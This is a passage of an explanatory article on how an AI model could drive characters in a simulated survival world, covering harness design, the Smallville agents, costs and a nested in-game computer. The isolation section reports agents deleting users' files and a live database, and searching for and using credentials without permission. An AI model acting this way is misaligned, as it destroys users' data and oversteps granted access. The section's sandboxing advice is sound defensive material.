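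## How the characters perceive, decide and speak

Once the outer world was running, GPT-6 Astra had to decide what each inhabitant would do next. Shumer has said only that his design has the model drive the characters, that they have to cooperate to stay alive, and that they can talk. It is unclear what input each character receives, how much it remembers or how often the model makes a decision for it.

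Any design has to solve the same few problems, though. We can follow an invented character, Ada, through the usual steps of one decision as she stands near a campfire at dusk.

### One decision from start to finish

Unreal Engine stores Ada's position, her warmth, the contents of her bag and the state of everything around her. The harness selects what she could notice, perhaps whatever is within twenty metres and not behind a wall, and turns it into text. The result might be "It is dusk. Your warmth is 34 out of 100. The campfire, 3 metres away, is burning low. Tomas is cutting a branch."

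The harness could also send the model a picture taken from Ada's eye height. A picture may include things that nobody thought to list, such as smoke on the horizon, but the model can misread it. Text is exact and usually takes less compute to process, but Ada can't perceive anything left out of it.

Next, the harness adds a description of Ada, the actions she can take and some of her memories. The model keeps nothing from earlier calls, so a quarrel Ada had with Tomas yesterday can affect this decision only if the harness includes it.

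The model then returns a tool call, for example to fetch wood from the pile behind the hut. The harness checks whether this is possible, because the pile may be empty or the model may have named a pile that doesn't exist. If the request is valid, ordinary engine code finds a route on the navigation mesh, plays the walking animation and moves two logs from the pile into Ada's arms.

Finally, the harness stores the result, which matters most when something fails. If Ada gets stuck in a doorway and the model receives no record of it, its next decision may be based on the false premise that the fire has fresh wood.

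The cycle starts again when Ada finishes the errand, a timer runs out or something interrupts her. With only a thirty-second timer, a wolf could reach her before the next cycle starts. A designer might therefore add a scripted reflex, such as running from wolves, that runs without calling the model.

### From a line of text to a voice

Speech is another action. If the model returns the line "Tomas, the fire needs wood" for Ada, the harness can show it as a subtitle or use a text-to-speech program to turn it into audio. Unreal can play the audio from Ada's position, so that it fades with distance, and move her lips to match.

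The recording is mainly for human viewers. For Tomas to "hear" Ada, the harness only has to copy her line, with her name attached, into his next input. A designer could use speech recognition to transcribe the recording instead, but this would add delay and mistakes, and the harness already has the text.

The harness also needs a rule for which characters hear a spoken line. If everyone hears every line, the characters can't keep secrets, and each remark makes everyone's next input longer. If the hearing range is too short, Ada may ask for wood and get no answer even though Tomas is in plain view.

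Unreal developers could buy components for such characters well before 2026. Replica Studios (2023) announced a plugin that connected OpenAI's language model, or one of the developer's choosing, to a library of more than 120 synthetic voices. The company intended it for games with human players, who notice delays. According to The Hustle's *We tried an AI video game and got eaten by a monster*, such characters often fail because they take too long to answer. The article describes *Fabula Rasa* as a rare success. In this virtual-reality game, players must persuade a medieval town not to feed them to a monster.

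Delay is less of a problem when both speakers are AI characters. A thirty-word line takes about twelve seconds to say aloud, but the harness can pass the text to the listener at once, and the model may have a reply ready before the recording ends. If Ada and Tomas start speaking in the same second, though, they may talk past each other, because the model generated each line without seeing the other. A simple harness avoids this by letting only one character speak at a time.

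24 Канал reports that Shumer "heard" the characters' conversations. This suggests that the characters had voices, but a reporter might also use "heard" for subtitles.

### Smallville and its 25 inhabitants

The best documented design for such characters is three years older than the outer world. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a small town called Smallville, whose 25 inhabitants ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. Smallville is a flat world seen from above, with a café, a bar, a park, a college dormitory, shops and houses. The researchers built the town by hand, so the language model generated only the inhabitants' behaviour.

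Each character began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy, loves his family and knows some of his neighbours better than others. The software split his description at the semicolons and stored each piece as one of his first memories.

A server tracked where everyone was and what they were doing, and sent each character information about the people and objects within a set visual range. The software stored the town as a tree, in which a house contains a kitchen and the kitchen contains a stove, and turned each branch into a sentence such as "there is a stove in the kitchen". Each character had its own copy of the parts it had seen, which could be out of date for rooms it hadn't visited for a while.

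To send a character somewhere, the software asked the model to choose an area, then a part of that area, and so on down to a single spot or object. Ordinary pathfinding code then moved the character there. When a character used an object, the software called the model again to determine the object's new state. For example, making an espresso changed the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee".

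Letting the model decide what happened to objects saved the researchers from programming a coffee machine, but a survival world needs stricter rules. If the model also controlled the food store, a hungry character might find it full when it should be empty. In Unreal, the developer can have code keep track of the fish instead.

#### Choosing what to remember

Everything a character perceived or did went into its memory stream, a list of short sentences in plain English. Each entry also had the times when the software created it and last used it. The list soon became too long to send to the model, so before each decision the software gave each entry three scores and sent only the memories with the highest totals.

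The first score, recency, started at 1 and was multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the memory was last retrieved. For the second, importance, the software prompted the model to rate each event from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up) when it entered the stream. Tidying a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.

The third score, relevance, compared the memory with the current situation. A language model turned both texts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent meaning. The software then calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. Texts about similar things score higher.

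The software then rescaled each kind of score so that the lowest value among the memories became 0 and the highest became 1. The total was

score = recency + importance + relevance

with equal weight on each.

Suppose Ada used this system, her fire was going out, and she had only three memories. The hours, ratings and similarities here are invented, and the last column is the total after rescaling.

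| Memory | Hours since last use | Importance | Similarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I ate berries by the stream | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Mira is stacking wood behind the hut | 10 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.66 |
| The fire went out and Tomas nearly froze | 72 | 9 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

The memory of the berries scores 1 for recency and 0 for importance and relevance. The woodpile scores 0.85 for recency, 0.14 for importance and 0.67 for relevance. The night when Tomas nearly froze scores 0 for recency but 1 for both importance and relevance, so it ranks first. If there is room for two memories, the model receives those of the night and the woodpile, which cover the danger of a dead fire and where to find wood. Without the importance score, the woodpile would rank first and the night would tie with the berries.

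The software measures a memory's recency from when it was last retrieved, not from when the event happened. A frightening memory retrieved today is therefore more likely to come up again tomorrow. In a survival world, this could make a group careful about its fire or stop the group from ever leaving it.

#### Reflecting and planning

Characters have trouble drawing conclusions from a list of events alone. Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a simulated student, whom he would like to spend an hour with. A version of Klaus with only observations in memory chose Wolfgang, the neighbour he met most often, though the two only ever passed each other. Maria was a better answer because she shared his interest in research, but no single memory recorded that.

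The researchers added a step called reflection, which ran whenever the importance ratings of a character's recent events added up to more than 150. In practice, this happened two or three times a day. The software sent the model the character's latest 100 memories and asked for three high-level questions about them. It then retrieved memories for each question and asked the model for five insights, with the numbers of the memories that supported each one. The software saved these insights in the stream as memories, so later reflections could build on them. With these insights in the stream, Klaus chose Maria when asked whom he would spend an hour with.

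When the software prompted the model only for what Klaus should do at that moment, he ate lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one, because lunch was a reasonable choice each time. To prevent this, the model first sketched a plan for the day in five to eight parts, then divided it into hours, and then into stretches of five to fifteen minutes. The software also stored the plan in the memory stream. At each step, it prompted the model to decide whether the character should react to what it had just perceived. If so, the model rewrote the plan from that point on.

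Conversations began with these reactions. In one example, John sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, and the software retrieves what John knows about him, including that Eddy is composing music for a class. The model's output is that John could ask about the music, and it then writes his question. The software treats the question like any other event Eddy perceives, so it retrieves Eddy's memories of his father, and the model writes an answer. The exchange continues until one of them decides to end it.

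Users could also give a character direct orders by speaking as its "inner voice". When the inner voice told John to run for election, he ran and let his family know. A viewer who saw only the family conversation would not have known why he was running.

#### How well it worked

The researchers interviewed the characters at the end of two game days to find out which parts of the design mattered. They asked about the characters' identities, memories and plans, how they would react to events such as a burning breakfast, and what they had concluded about other people. They also produced answers with parts of the memory switched off, and hired online workers to answer in character after watching a replay. One hundred evaluators then ranked the answers by how believable they were.

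The researchers converted the rankings with TrueSkill, a system for rating video-game players in which a higher number means winning more comparisons.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human workers | 22.95 |
| Without observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Removing the characters' observations lowered their scores the most, as one would expect in an interview about their lives. Removing planning lowered scores by little more than one point, but this probably understates its value. Every version drew on memories from the same two days, which the characters had lived through with the full design, so the interview couldn't capture mistakes a character might make without plans, such as eating lunch three times.

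The result against humans is weaker than it sounds, because the workers weren't professional writers and the researchers wanted them only as a basic standard. Park and colleagues also report a gap of eight standard deviations between the full design and the version with no memory. Those deviations measure the uncertainty in each rating, which shrinks as more people vote, so the gap doesn't show how much more believable the full design was.

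In the other test, all 25 characters lived together for the two days. At the start, only Isabella, who runs the café, knew that she wanted to give a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 characters knew. News that Sam was running for mayor spread from one character to eight. To confirm that these characters had been told, the researchers found the conversation in each one's memory stream. The share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs.

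Twelve characters heard about the party from Isabella or others, and five came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they were busy, and four expressed interest when asked but had never put the party in their plans. The researchers had supplied Isabella's intention to hold the party and Maria's crush on Klaus, whom Maria invited. The model and the software around it produced the invitations, the decorations and the guests' arrival at the right time.

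Some of the failures are also informative. Tom remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but wasn't sure there was a party, because the software had retrieved only one of the two memories. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Several characters walked into an occupied bathroom because the world called it a dorm bathroom, and dorm bathrooms usually have room for more than one person. The researchers suggested renaming it a "one-person bathroom", which would change the characters' behaviour without changing the model.

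The characters were also too agreeable. Isabella rarely refused suggestions for her party, which included a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she later reported an interest in English literature. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a chat model to follow requests politely. A similar tendency in GPT-6 Astra would make it easier for Shumer's characters to divide up work, even without much political skill.

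### What later designs changed

Smallville needed its memory system partly because its model had a small context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. GPT-6 Astra's window of more than a million tokens could hold many hours of a character's life without any selection, but price is now the bigger obstacle. Sending 500,000 tokens of memories would cost $5 per decision at the launch price, before any discount for repeated text, so it still makes sense to select which memories to send.

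Newer harnesses can also keep more than a list of events. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running the same model on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, it scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. When the harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, the model scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000. A survival world isn't a puzzle benchmark, but if Shumer's characters seemed forgetful or inconsistent, the harness would be the first thing to check.

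*Project Sid (2024)*, which describes large groups of AI characters in Minecraft, criticises earlier work for making agents take turns and restricting them to rigid channels of communication. Turns are easy to program, but they prevent a character from, for example, calling for help while another is talking. According to TechRadar's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft*, each character in Project Sid combined a language model with modules for particular tasks.

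One such addition is a model of the other characters. In Smallville, what John knew about Eddy was scattered through his memories, and the software had to summarise it again when they met. *What is Project Sid?*, a first-hand account of the newer design, describes agents that keep track of each other's behaviour, views and needs, and use this when they talk. With a similar model, Ada could ask Mira for wood because Mira usually has some, rather than ask whoever is closest.

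### How the interface changes the player

GPT-6 Astra's own game runs show how much depends on the information a model receives and the actions it can take. Each run was a demonstration in which the model controlled a single player rather than a population, so the differences between runs can't be attributed to the interface alone.

In the Portal run, the model received screenshots and the exact position of its character. It sent back a sequence of inputs through the Model Context Protocol, and a modified program called SourcePauseTool carried them out. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* (2026), the game paused while the model was thinking. Notebookcheck calls this a clever workaround for a language model being too slow for the game's physics. A player may have to fly into one opening and out of another at speed, and without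 the pause, a model that needs several seconds to think would act too late.

The full run lasted about 24 hours, but the video without the pauses lasts about two, so each of the 3,336 tool calls produced about two seconds of action on average. The coordinates also helped, because judging distance from a flat picture is hard and a small error can send a player into a wall.

A harness could pause a survival world in the same way. With several characters, it could send all their calls at once and wait for the slowest answer before resuming. If the world keeps running, a character may freeze to death before the model returns a decision on whether to fetch wood. It is unclear whether Shumer paused the world. If he did and cut the pauses from his footage, the conversations would look much quicker than they were.

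GPT-6 Astra also played the starting zone of World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, using server data and no images. Such data can include a creature's identity and location, so the model doesn't have to recognise a wolf in a dark forest. However, if the harness passes on all the server's data, a character can learn about a wolf hidden behind a hill. Anyone who built Shumer's characters on game data would have had to decide how much of it to withhold from them.

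#### 141 hours of Minecraft

GPT-6 Astra had neither of these advantages in the Minecraft run, because it looked at the screen and worked the controls as a person would. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran the test for 141 hours and streamed it live. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, the model got further in the game than any earlier AI system.

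According to IT之家's *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model built a semi-automatic farm for blazes, which are fiery monsters, and collected six of the rods they drop. It also killed several endermen in another dangerous region and took three ender pearls. A player needs both materials to reach the dragon at the end of the game. The model put them in a wooden chest at its camp, next to the bed that marked where it would reappear after dying. Then a creeper, a monster that walks up to players and explodes, destroyed the chest and the bed.

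After that, the model stopped exploring and fighting and farmed potatoes for hours. It kept reminding itself to carry valuables at all times and never leave them in an unprotected chest. It also began treating green things with caution. It once mistook sugar cane for a creeper, and later wrote itself a reminder that the tall green thing ahead was sugar cane. Viewers of the stream unsuccessfully urged it to get on with the adventure, but it is unclear whether their messages reached the model.

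Tom's Hardware describes the model as apparently sad and defeated, while IT之家 reports that researchers were still debating whether it was imitating an emotion or simply performing worse after a bad result. The reminders suggest a less dramatic explanation. A model's next decision depends on the text in its input, which now contained repeated warnings about losing things, and potatoes are a safe response to such warnings. Each cautious hour would then have added more cautious text, much as a memory in Smallville became fresh again each time the software retrieved it. Checking this would require a full record of the model's input and ideally a second run without the warnings.

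The interface probably made the problem worse, because sugar cane and a creeper can both look like a patch of green on a screen, whereas each would have been labeled in game data. The screen also shows only what is in front of the player, and creepers often approach from behind.

The outer world was also a survival world, so its characters could have fallen into the same kind of rut after a bad winter or a lost food store. They might have been able to get each other out of it. If Ada had given up on everything except potatoes, Tomas might have talked her out of it, unless his own input was full of the same warnings. A shared disaster would have put those warnings into everyone's memory.

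### What a population costs to run

The cost of running the characters depends mainly on how often the harness calls the model and how much text it sends. Suppose six characters each make one decision every 30 seconds, with 4,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per call. These numbers are assumptions, not Shumer's.

Six characters each making two calls a minute make 720 calls an hour. At the launch prices, the 2.88 million input tokens cost $28.80 and the 144,000 output tokens cost $7.20. That is $36 an hour, or 5 cents a call, without any discount for cached text. Running the world continuously would cost $864 a day.

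The assumed output is the figure most likely to be too low, because models like GPT-6 Astra reason before they answer and OpenAI charges for that reasoning as output. If each decision took another 1,000 reasoning tokens, the hourly cost would double to $72. The Portal run averaged about 17 cents a call at list prices, and at that rate the six characters would cost about $123 an hour.

A memory system like Smallville's would add calls that never appear on screen, because the model would have to rate each new event, write reflections and revise plans. Simulating two game days cost Park and colleagues thousands of dollars in tokens and took several real days. Conversation also adds calls. If two characters exchange ten lines in a minute, that takes at least ten calls, compared with four from the timer alone.

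To reduce the cost, a cheaper model could rate the memories, and the harness could request a new decision only when something changes. A sleeping character needs no decisions, so if all six slept for eight hours in every 24 and game time matched real time, the daily cost in the first example would fall from $864 to $576.

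## The computer in the game and the world written on it

A computer in a video game is usually a prop, a monitor-shaped mesh with a still picture on the screen. A character who sits at it can do little more than play a typing animation. To make the computer work, a developer has to connect it to a real program that accepts code, runs it and returns the output.

A language model can also fake a computer by making up what appears on its screen. In Smallville, the model decided what happened to a coffee machine when somebody used it, and a designer could treat a computer the same way. A character could then type in a simulation of a village and read that the harvest had been good, although no code had run and nothing had tracked the grain. 24 Канал reports that Shumer gave the characters a computer capable of running simulations, so that computer presumably executed code.

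### From the chair to the monitor

Suppose Ada, the invented character from the campfire, has a computer in her hut. The harness adds it to the description of her surroundings, perhaps as "There is a computer on the desk. You can write programs and run them on it." It also adds an action to her list that takes code as its input, because she can't run programs without one.

The model returns a call to sit down, and Unreal walks Ada to the chair. The model then writes the whole program in one tool call, so it doesn't have to press keys one at a time. A program of 200 short lines might come to 2,000 tokens, which would cost ten cents at the launch price. The engine can move Ada's fingers in the meantime, but this doesn't affect the code.

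The harness saves the code as a file and runs it with an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in a language such as Python. If line 41 refers to a river that the code hasn't defined, the interpreter stops and returns an error. The harness adds the error to Ada's next input, and the model sends a corrected version.

Once the program works, it has to keep running after the call that started it ends. Otherwise the inner world would stop as soon as Ada got up to fetch wood. The harness can leave the program running in the background and give Ada more actions, such as reading its latest output, changing the code or shutting it down.

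The output has to reach both the model and the viewers. The program might draw its world as a map several times a second, and Unreal can put each new picture on the monitor's surface, as games do for working televisions and security screens. The model needs its own copy, either as an image or as text. If the harness sends only a line such as "40 residents, 12 hungry", the model gets no information about the map that viewers see, and if it sends nothing, Ada can't find out how her world is doing.

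24 Канал reports only that a character sat down at the virtual PC and programmed a world with inhabitants, and that the characters chose what to put in it. Any account of the steps in between, including where the code ran, which language it was in and what the monitor showed, is inference. The next section discusses how much of a choice it was to use the computer.

Without the code, it is unclear how much programming the character did. 24 Канал calls the machine a special computer for simulations, which could mean an ordinary programming environment or a kit with ready-made maps and residents. With such a kit, the character might have produced an impressive world by writing a few lines and changing some settings.

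### Two programs side by side

The outer world almost certainly didn't compute the inner one, despite the phrase "a simulation inside a simulation," because Unreal doesn't simulate the chips in a desktop computer. The simplest way to build Shumer's machine is to run the character's code as an ordinary program alongside Unreal, on the same hardware or on another computer, and show its output in the scene.

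In that arrangement, the two worlds are separate programs running side by side. If a tree fell on Ada's desk, the inner world would keep running unless somebody had written a rule to stop it. If Unreal crashed, the inner residents could keep looking for food, but there would be no monitor to show them. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the code, ran on OpenAI's servers rather than in either world.

True nesting would require the outer world's own rules to do the computing. Minecraft players have built computers that work this way. Geeks Around Globe's *Minecraft Creator Simulates ChatGPT Style AI With 5M Parameters Using Just Redstone* describes the work of Sammyuri, a YouTuber who makes computers out of redstone, an in-game material that behaves like electrical wiring. Redstone dust carries a current, repeaters extend it, and a redstone torch turns an "on" signal into an "off" one. Players can combine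 these parts into logic gates, which combine signals by rules such as "on only if both inputs are on", and can build a processor and its memory from enough gates.

In 2021, Sammyuri built a processor that could handle basic graphics, and in 2022, a version of Minecraft that runs inside Minecraft. A full-colour version followed in 2024. The word "inside" is accurate here because the inner game stops when the outer game pauses, and a player with a pickaxe could break it by removing the wrong piece of wire.

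Sammyuri's next project, CraftGPT, is a small language model made of redstone. It took several months to build and has 5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to Geeks Around Globe, it can make only basic small talk. Still, CraftGPT is the closest thing to what the headlines would require if read strictly, which is a world whose own physics runs the model that controls the characters in the world inside it.

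Nesting worlds this way is very slow, and each layer multiplies the delay. If the outer world needs 1,000 steps to compute one step of the inner world, and the inner world needs 1,000 steps to compute one step of a third, the third world runs a million times slower than the first. When the worlds run as programs side by side, each new one adds only its own work. This is a strong reason not to nest several layers in Unreal.

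Someone with access to Shumer's setup could check whether the inner world is a separate program by pausing only Unreal. If the map on the monitor has changed when the game resumes, the inner world is separate. An unchanged map would be less conclusive, because the harness might pause both programs together.

The result is still genuine. A model acting as a character wrote the code in response to that character's surroundings, and the result appeared on an object that the other characters could presumably walk up to. The inner world belongs to the outer one in story and authorship, though its computation very likely ran separately from the game.

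### Who lives in the inner world

The inner world's "residents" could be scripted or model-driven, and the difference in the code can be surprisingly small. Suppose Ada's program updates its residents like this:

```
for resident in residents:
    resident.hunger += 1
    if resident.hunger > 50:
        resident.step_towards(nearest_food(resident))
    else:
        resident.wander()
```

These residents are scripted. Each one gets a little hungrier on every step and wanders until its hunger passes 50, then heads for food. An ordinary laptop could run thousands of them without a network connection or OpenAI fees. They could still surprise Ada, since forty residents following the same rule might all converge on one berry bush, strip it and starve together, even though nobody wrote a famine into the program.

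The model-driven version looks even simpler:

```
for resident in residents:
    resident.hunger += 1
    resident.do(ask_model(describe(resident)))
```

Carrying out the last line takes most of the work. The program has to reach a language model, either through a network connection and an account to pay for the calls, or by using a smaller model on the same machine. It also needs its own harness, which GPT-6 Astra could plausibly write. But the program can't contact a model unless Shumer's setup allows the connection, and a cautious person would switch off network access by default.

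Watching the residents won't settle whether they are scripted. Their conversation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model could have written 500 lines of dialogue into the program beforehand. A scripted resident might then make a good joke about the berry shortage and repeat it another day.

A record of the requests sent to language models while the inner world was running would show whether its residents are model-driven or scripted. If some requests describe an inner resident's situation and the answers determine what it does next, that resident is model-driven. If only the outer characters make requests, the inner ones are scripted. Without such a record, someone could cut the program's access to all models for a few minutes. Scripted residents would carry on as before, while model-driven ones would stand still or follow any simple backup rule the program had.

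Neither the record nor the code has turned up, so scripted residents remain the safer assumption.

### What more layers would cost

Scripted residents would have added almost nothing to Shumer's bill. Model-driven residents would cost about as much as any other characters, roughly $6 an hour each under the assumptions used for the outer world. If those residents also had computers, they could build more worlds, and the cost could rise very quickly.

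Suppose that every world has n characters, and that k of them each build another world of the same size. There is one world in the first layer, k in the second, k × k in the third, and so on. With L layers, the total number of characters is

n(1 + k + k² + ... + k^(L−1))

Here are the totals for worlds of six characters, with the hourly cost at $6 a character:

| Layers | One builder per world (k = 1) | Two builders (k = 2) | All six build (k = 6) |
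|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 ($36) | 6 ($36) | 6 ($36) |
| 2 | 12 ($72) | 18 ($108) | 42 ($252) |
| 3 | 18 ($108) | 42 ($252) | 258 ($1,548) |
| 4 | 24 ($144) | 90 ($540) | 1,554 ($9,324) |

With one builder per world, each layer adds the same $36 an hour. With six builders per world, a third layer brings the total to $1,548 an hour, or about $37,000 a day, and a fourth multiplies it by six again. Even if a character in the fourth layer appears only as a dot on a screen within a screen, each of its decisions uses as many tokens as one of Ada's.

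Six dollars may well be too low, because the bill OODA Loop reports for the Portal run works out to nearly $24 an hour for one agent. At that rate, the 258 characters would cost about $6,100 an hour.

Most of the cost comes from the last layer, which holds 216 of the 258 characters. Scripting those characters would cut the bill from $1,548 to $252. A designer could therefore give that layer an enormous population for very little money, as long as those residents didn't need to think.

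In Shumer's experiment, one character built one world, so the nearest entry is two layers with k = 1. As an illustration, with six characters in each world, that would cost $72 an hour if all of them were model-driven and $36 if the inner ones were scripted. Nothing suggests that the inner residents had a computer, and if they didn't, the inner world was the last layer.

### Isolation and the deleted files

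The programs Ada runs execute on real hardware, so a mistake in the code can damage things outside the game, whereas a log she drops can at worst end up in the wrong place. Shumer had good reason to know this, because GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost every file on his Mac in July 2026, about two months before the experiment became public.

eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes Shumer's screenshot as showing the agent running `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. A Chinese report on the deletions, *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), says that when Shumer asked the model what had happened, it answered that it had caused a serious loss of data and had stopped the process, though by then many files were gone. He warned others not to give GPT-5.6 full permissions on any machine that mattered.

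OpenAI looked into a handful of such reports. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the explanation from Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI. Most often, the user had given Codex full access and turned off its sandbox, which limits what its commands can reach. The model then tried to change `$HOME`, which normally refers to the user's personal folder, to refer to a temporary folder, and later deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

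This mistake is easy to make because a change to `$HOME` may apply in one command window and not in another. If the model makes the change in one window and runs its clean-up in another, a command meant to delete a scratch folder deletes the user's documents instead. It's unclear whether this happened to Shumer, but it would be enough to explain his case.

Other users lost data in different ways. Joey Kudish, a developer, wrote on X that the model had finished his task correctly, then begun a clean-up he hadn't requested. eWeek reports that a sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home directory. Bruno Lemos, another developer, wanted only a little sample data to test an app on his own machine, but the model wiped his live database after the tests. 鹭羽 notes that Lemos had made a manual backup an hour earlier.

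OpenAI had seen the tendency before the release. According to *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026), OpenAI warned in the system card, its report on a model's tests and risks, that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to treat an action as permitted unless someone had clearly forbidden it. In one case, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines named 1, 2 and 3. It couldn't find them, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7. In another, it couldn't read some cloud files, so it searched the computer for login credentials, found some in a hidden cache and used them without permission.

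The second case is relevant to the computer in the game. If the character's program could read a file containing the credentials for Shumer's OpenAI account, the program could start calling a model at his expense without anyone deciding that it should. The model could then control the inner residents.

A program on the same machine as the Unreal Editor might also be able to reach the outer world, because the Unreal MCP server doesn't require a password. If Shumer's editor had this server running and the character's code could connect to it, that code could have moved the trees outside the hut or set the character's warmth to 100. A finished game exposes only the tools its developers have marked as safe for it, but Epic Games notes that those can make changes too. There is no report that anything like this happened.

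The usual precaution is to run the character's code in a sandbox with its own small set of files, no credentials and no network access. The harness passes code in and takes text and pictures out. The sandbox also needs limits on processor time, memory and storage, because a bug that doubles the number of residents at each step would turn one resident into over a billion after thirty steps. If something goes wrong, the harness can replace the sandbox with a fresh copy. That would destroy the inner world, so it's worth saving the code and the residents' state somewhere the program can't delete them.

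Model-driven residents make isolation harder because their program has to send requests to a model outside the isolated environment. A designer could allow this through a small separate program that holds the credentials, forwards requests to the model and blocks everything else. The same program can also track how much the requests cost.

The spending limit has to cover all the layers together. A limit of $6 an hour for each character doesn't cap the total if characters can create more characters. At that rate, a single budget of $500 would run the 18 characters in three layers with one builder each for about four and a half hours. The 258 characters would use it up in just under twenty minutes, and then every world would stop at once.

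Shumer considers GPT-6 Astra more careful than the model that emptied his Mac, and less inclined to act on its own initiative. That should make accidents rarer, but it would still be unwise to give full access to a character whose job is to try things out on a computer. It is unclear what protection he used, though after what happened in July he probably used some.

### The joke about simulation theory

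On 5 September, *People Messing With New Model Of ChatGPT Are Creating Extremely Compelling* (Italiano, 2026) presented the experiments as "potentially horrifying" evidence that we live in a simulation. The headline refers to "people" and doesn't name Shumer. If his in-game computer was among the experiments, the inner world was public within a day of the first Russian report on the survival world, earlier than 24 Канал's coverage suggests.

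Shumer was joking when he wrote that simulation theory might be true, but the idea has a serious argument behind it, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003 as *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* StarTalk Radio's *Cosmic Queries* (2025), an interview with Bostrom, outlines his argument that at least one of three things must be true. Either civilisations almost always die out before they can simulate people like their ancestors, or they almost always lose interest in doing so, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation.

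The reasoning is a matter of counting. Let f be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that survive long enough to run detailed simulations of their own past. Let N be the average number of these simulations that each surviving civilisation runs. For every real history there are then fN simulated ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, the fraction of all people who live in simulations is

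fN/(fN + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred survives and each survivor runs 1,000 simulations, fN is 10 and the fraction is 10/11, or about 91%. The fraction is small only if fN is small, which means either few civilisations survive or the survivors run few simulations. To get from the fraction to our own chances, Bostrom also assumes that we have no special evidence about whether we are simulated.

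Shumer's experiment could at most be evidence about N, the number of simulations that capable beings choose to run. A character had the means to make a world and made one, which fits a high N slightly better than a low one, but this evidence is very weak. Shumer said the outcome was close to inevitable once he had supplied a computer for simulations. GPT-6 Astra also learned from human writing, which is full of simulated worlds and probably includes much about Bostrom's argument, so its behaviour mostly reflects an interest that people already had. A small program with some residents is also nothing like a simulation of a civilisation's whole past.

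The experiment has no bearing on f, because the survival of a few characters in a game isn't evidence of how long civilisations last. It also doesn't test the argument's most important assumption, that a computer program of the right kind would be conscious. Bostrom assumes this without trying to prove it. If it were false, the people in the simulated histories would have no experiences, and we could rule out being among them because we do. Writing a program doesn't show that a character has experiences, and there is even less reason to think so of a resident that walks towards food whenever a number passes 50.

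## How much the agent decided for itself

24 Канал reports that the character sat down at the computer and programmed the inner world "on its own". Several earlier decisions made this possible, though, and Shumer made some of them. A decision counts as the model's own if its output settled the matter and no person had specified the result. By that measure, the decisions divide roughly as follows:

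| Decision | Who most likely made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Have a survival world | Shumer | Two news reports agree |
| Let the characters speak | Shumer, or GPT-6 Astra as builder | Nothing settles it |
| Talk about tools and jobs | GPT-6 Astra as the characters | One report, prompts unknown |
| Supply a computer for simulations | Shumer | His own words, in translation |
| Use the computer | GPT-6 Astra as one character | One report, prompts unknown |
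| Build a world on it | GPT-6 Astra as one character | No report of an instruction |
| Choose what the world contains | GPT-6 Astra as one or more characters | One report, which names no source |

GPT-6 Astra probably made most of its decisions while building the world. A request for a survival world leaves thousands of details open, such as how cold the nights get and where the stream runs. OpenAI advertises that the model fills routine gaps from context and asks the user when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where it can but waits for input on consequential decisions.

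The model needed little instruction to repair Shumer's broken service. He typed "down, please fix" on his phone and put it away, and an hour later a friend told him the service was running again. The model had worked out what was wrong and how to fix it, but Shumer had still given it the job. The inner world is more interesting because a character in it may have taken on a job that nobody had given it.

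### Whether anyone asked the characters to talk

PlayGround.ru's account leaves open whether Shumer asked for characters who could talk or GPT-6 Astra added speech on its own while building, and nobody could tell which from the footage. If the model added speech without a request, that was a bigger decision than what the characters would say in any single conversation.

The characters' prompts could also encourage speech to very different degrees. "You can talk to people nearby" only permits it, "work with the others to survive" makes it an obvious thing to do, and "agree every morning on who does what" requires it. If the characters really did start the discussion on their own, their prompts can't have contained an instruction like the third. They could easily have contained the second, because Shumer wanted a world in which the group had to cooperate.

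The subject of the conversation doesn't help much, because a group that will freeze or starve unless it cooperates can be expected to talk about tools and jobs. A conversation about whether the moon looked bigger last night would have been harder to trace back to Shumer's request.

Shumer could test the prompt's effect by running the same world with and without the sentence about cooperation, then comparing how often the characters speak and what they discuss. They would probably talk in both versions, because chat models are trained on a lot of conversation. If they divided up the work only when the prompt mentioned cooperation, the prompt would explain most of the scene that Shumer overheard.

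### The case for and against initiative

The best argument that the agent acted on its own initiative is that no report mentions an instruction to build the inner world. Shumer supplied the computer, but a character had to choose it over everything else it could do, in a world that presumably still required food and firewood. A character that was only following an instruction to survive should have given programming a simulated village low priority, because the village wouldn't help it survive.

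The program also required many choices that the computer didn't determine. The inner world could have been an island or a city, with five residents or five hundred, and they could have been immortal. If the characters really made these choices themselves, as 24 Канал reports, the contents are probably the part of the inner world that Shumer influenced least.

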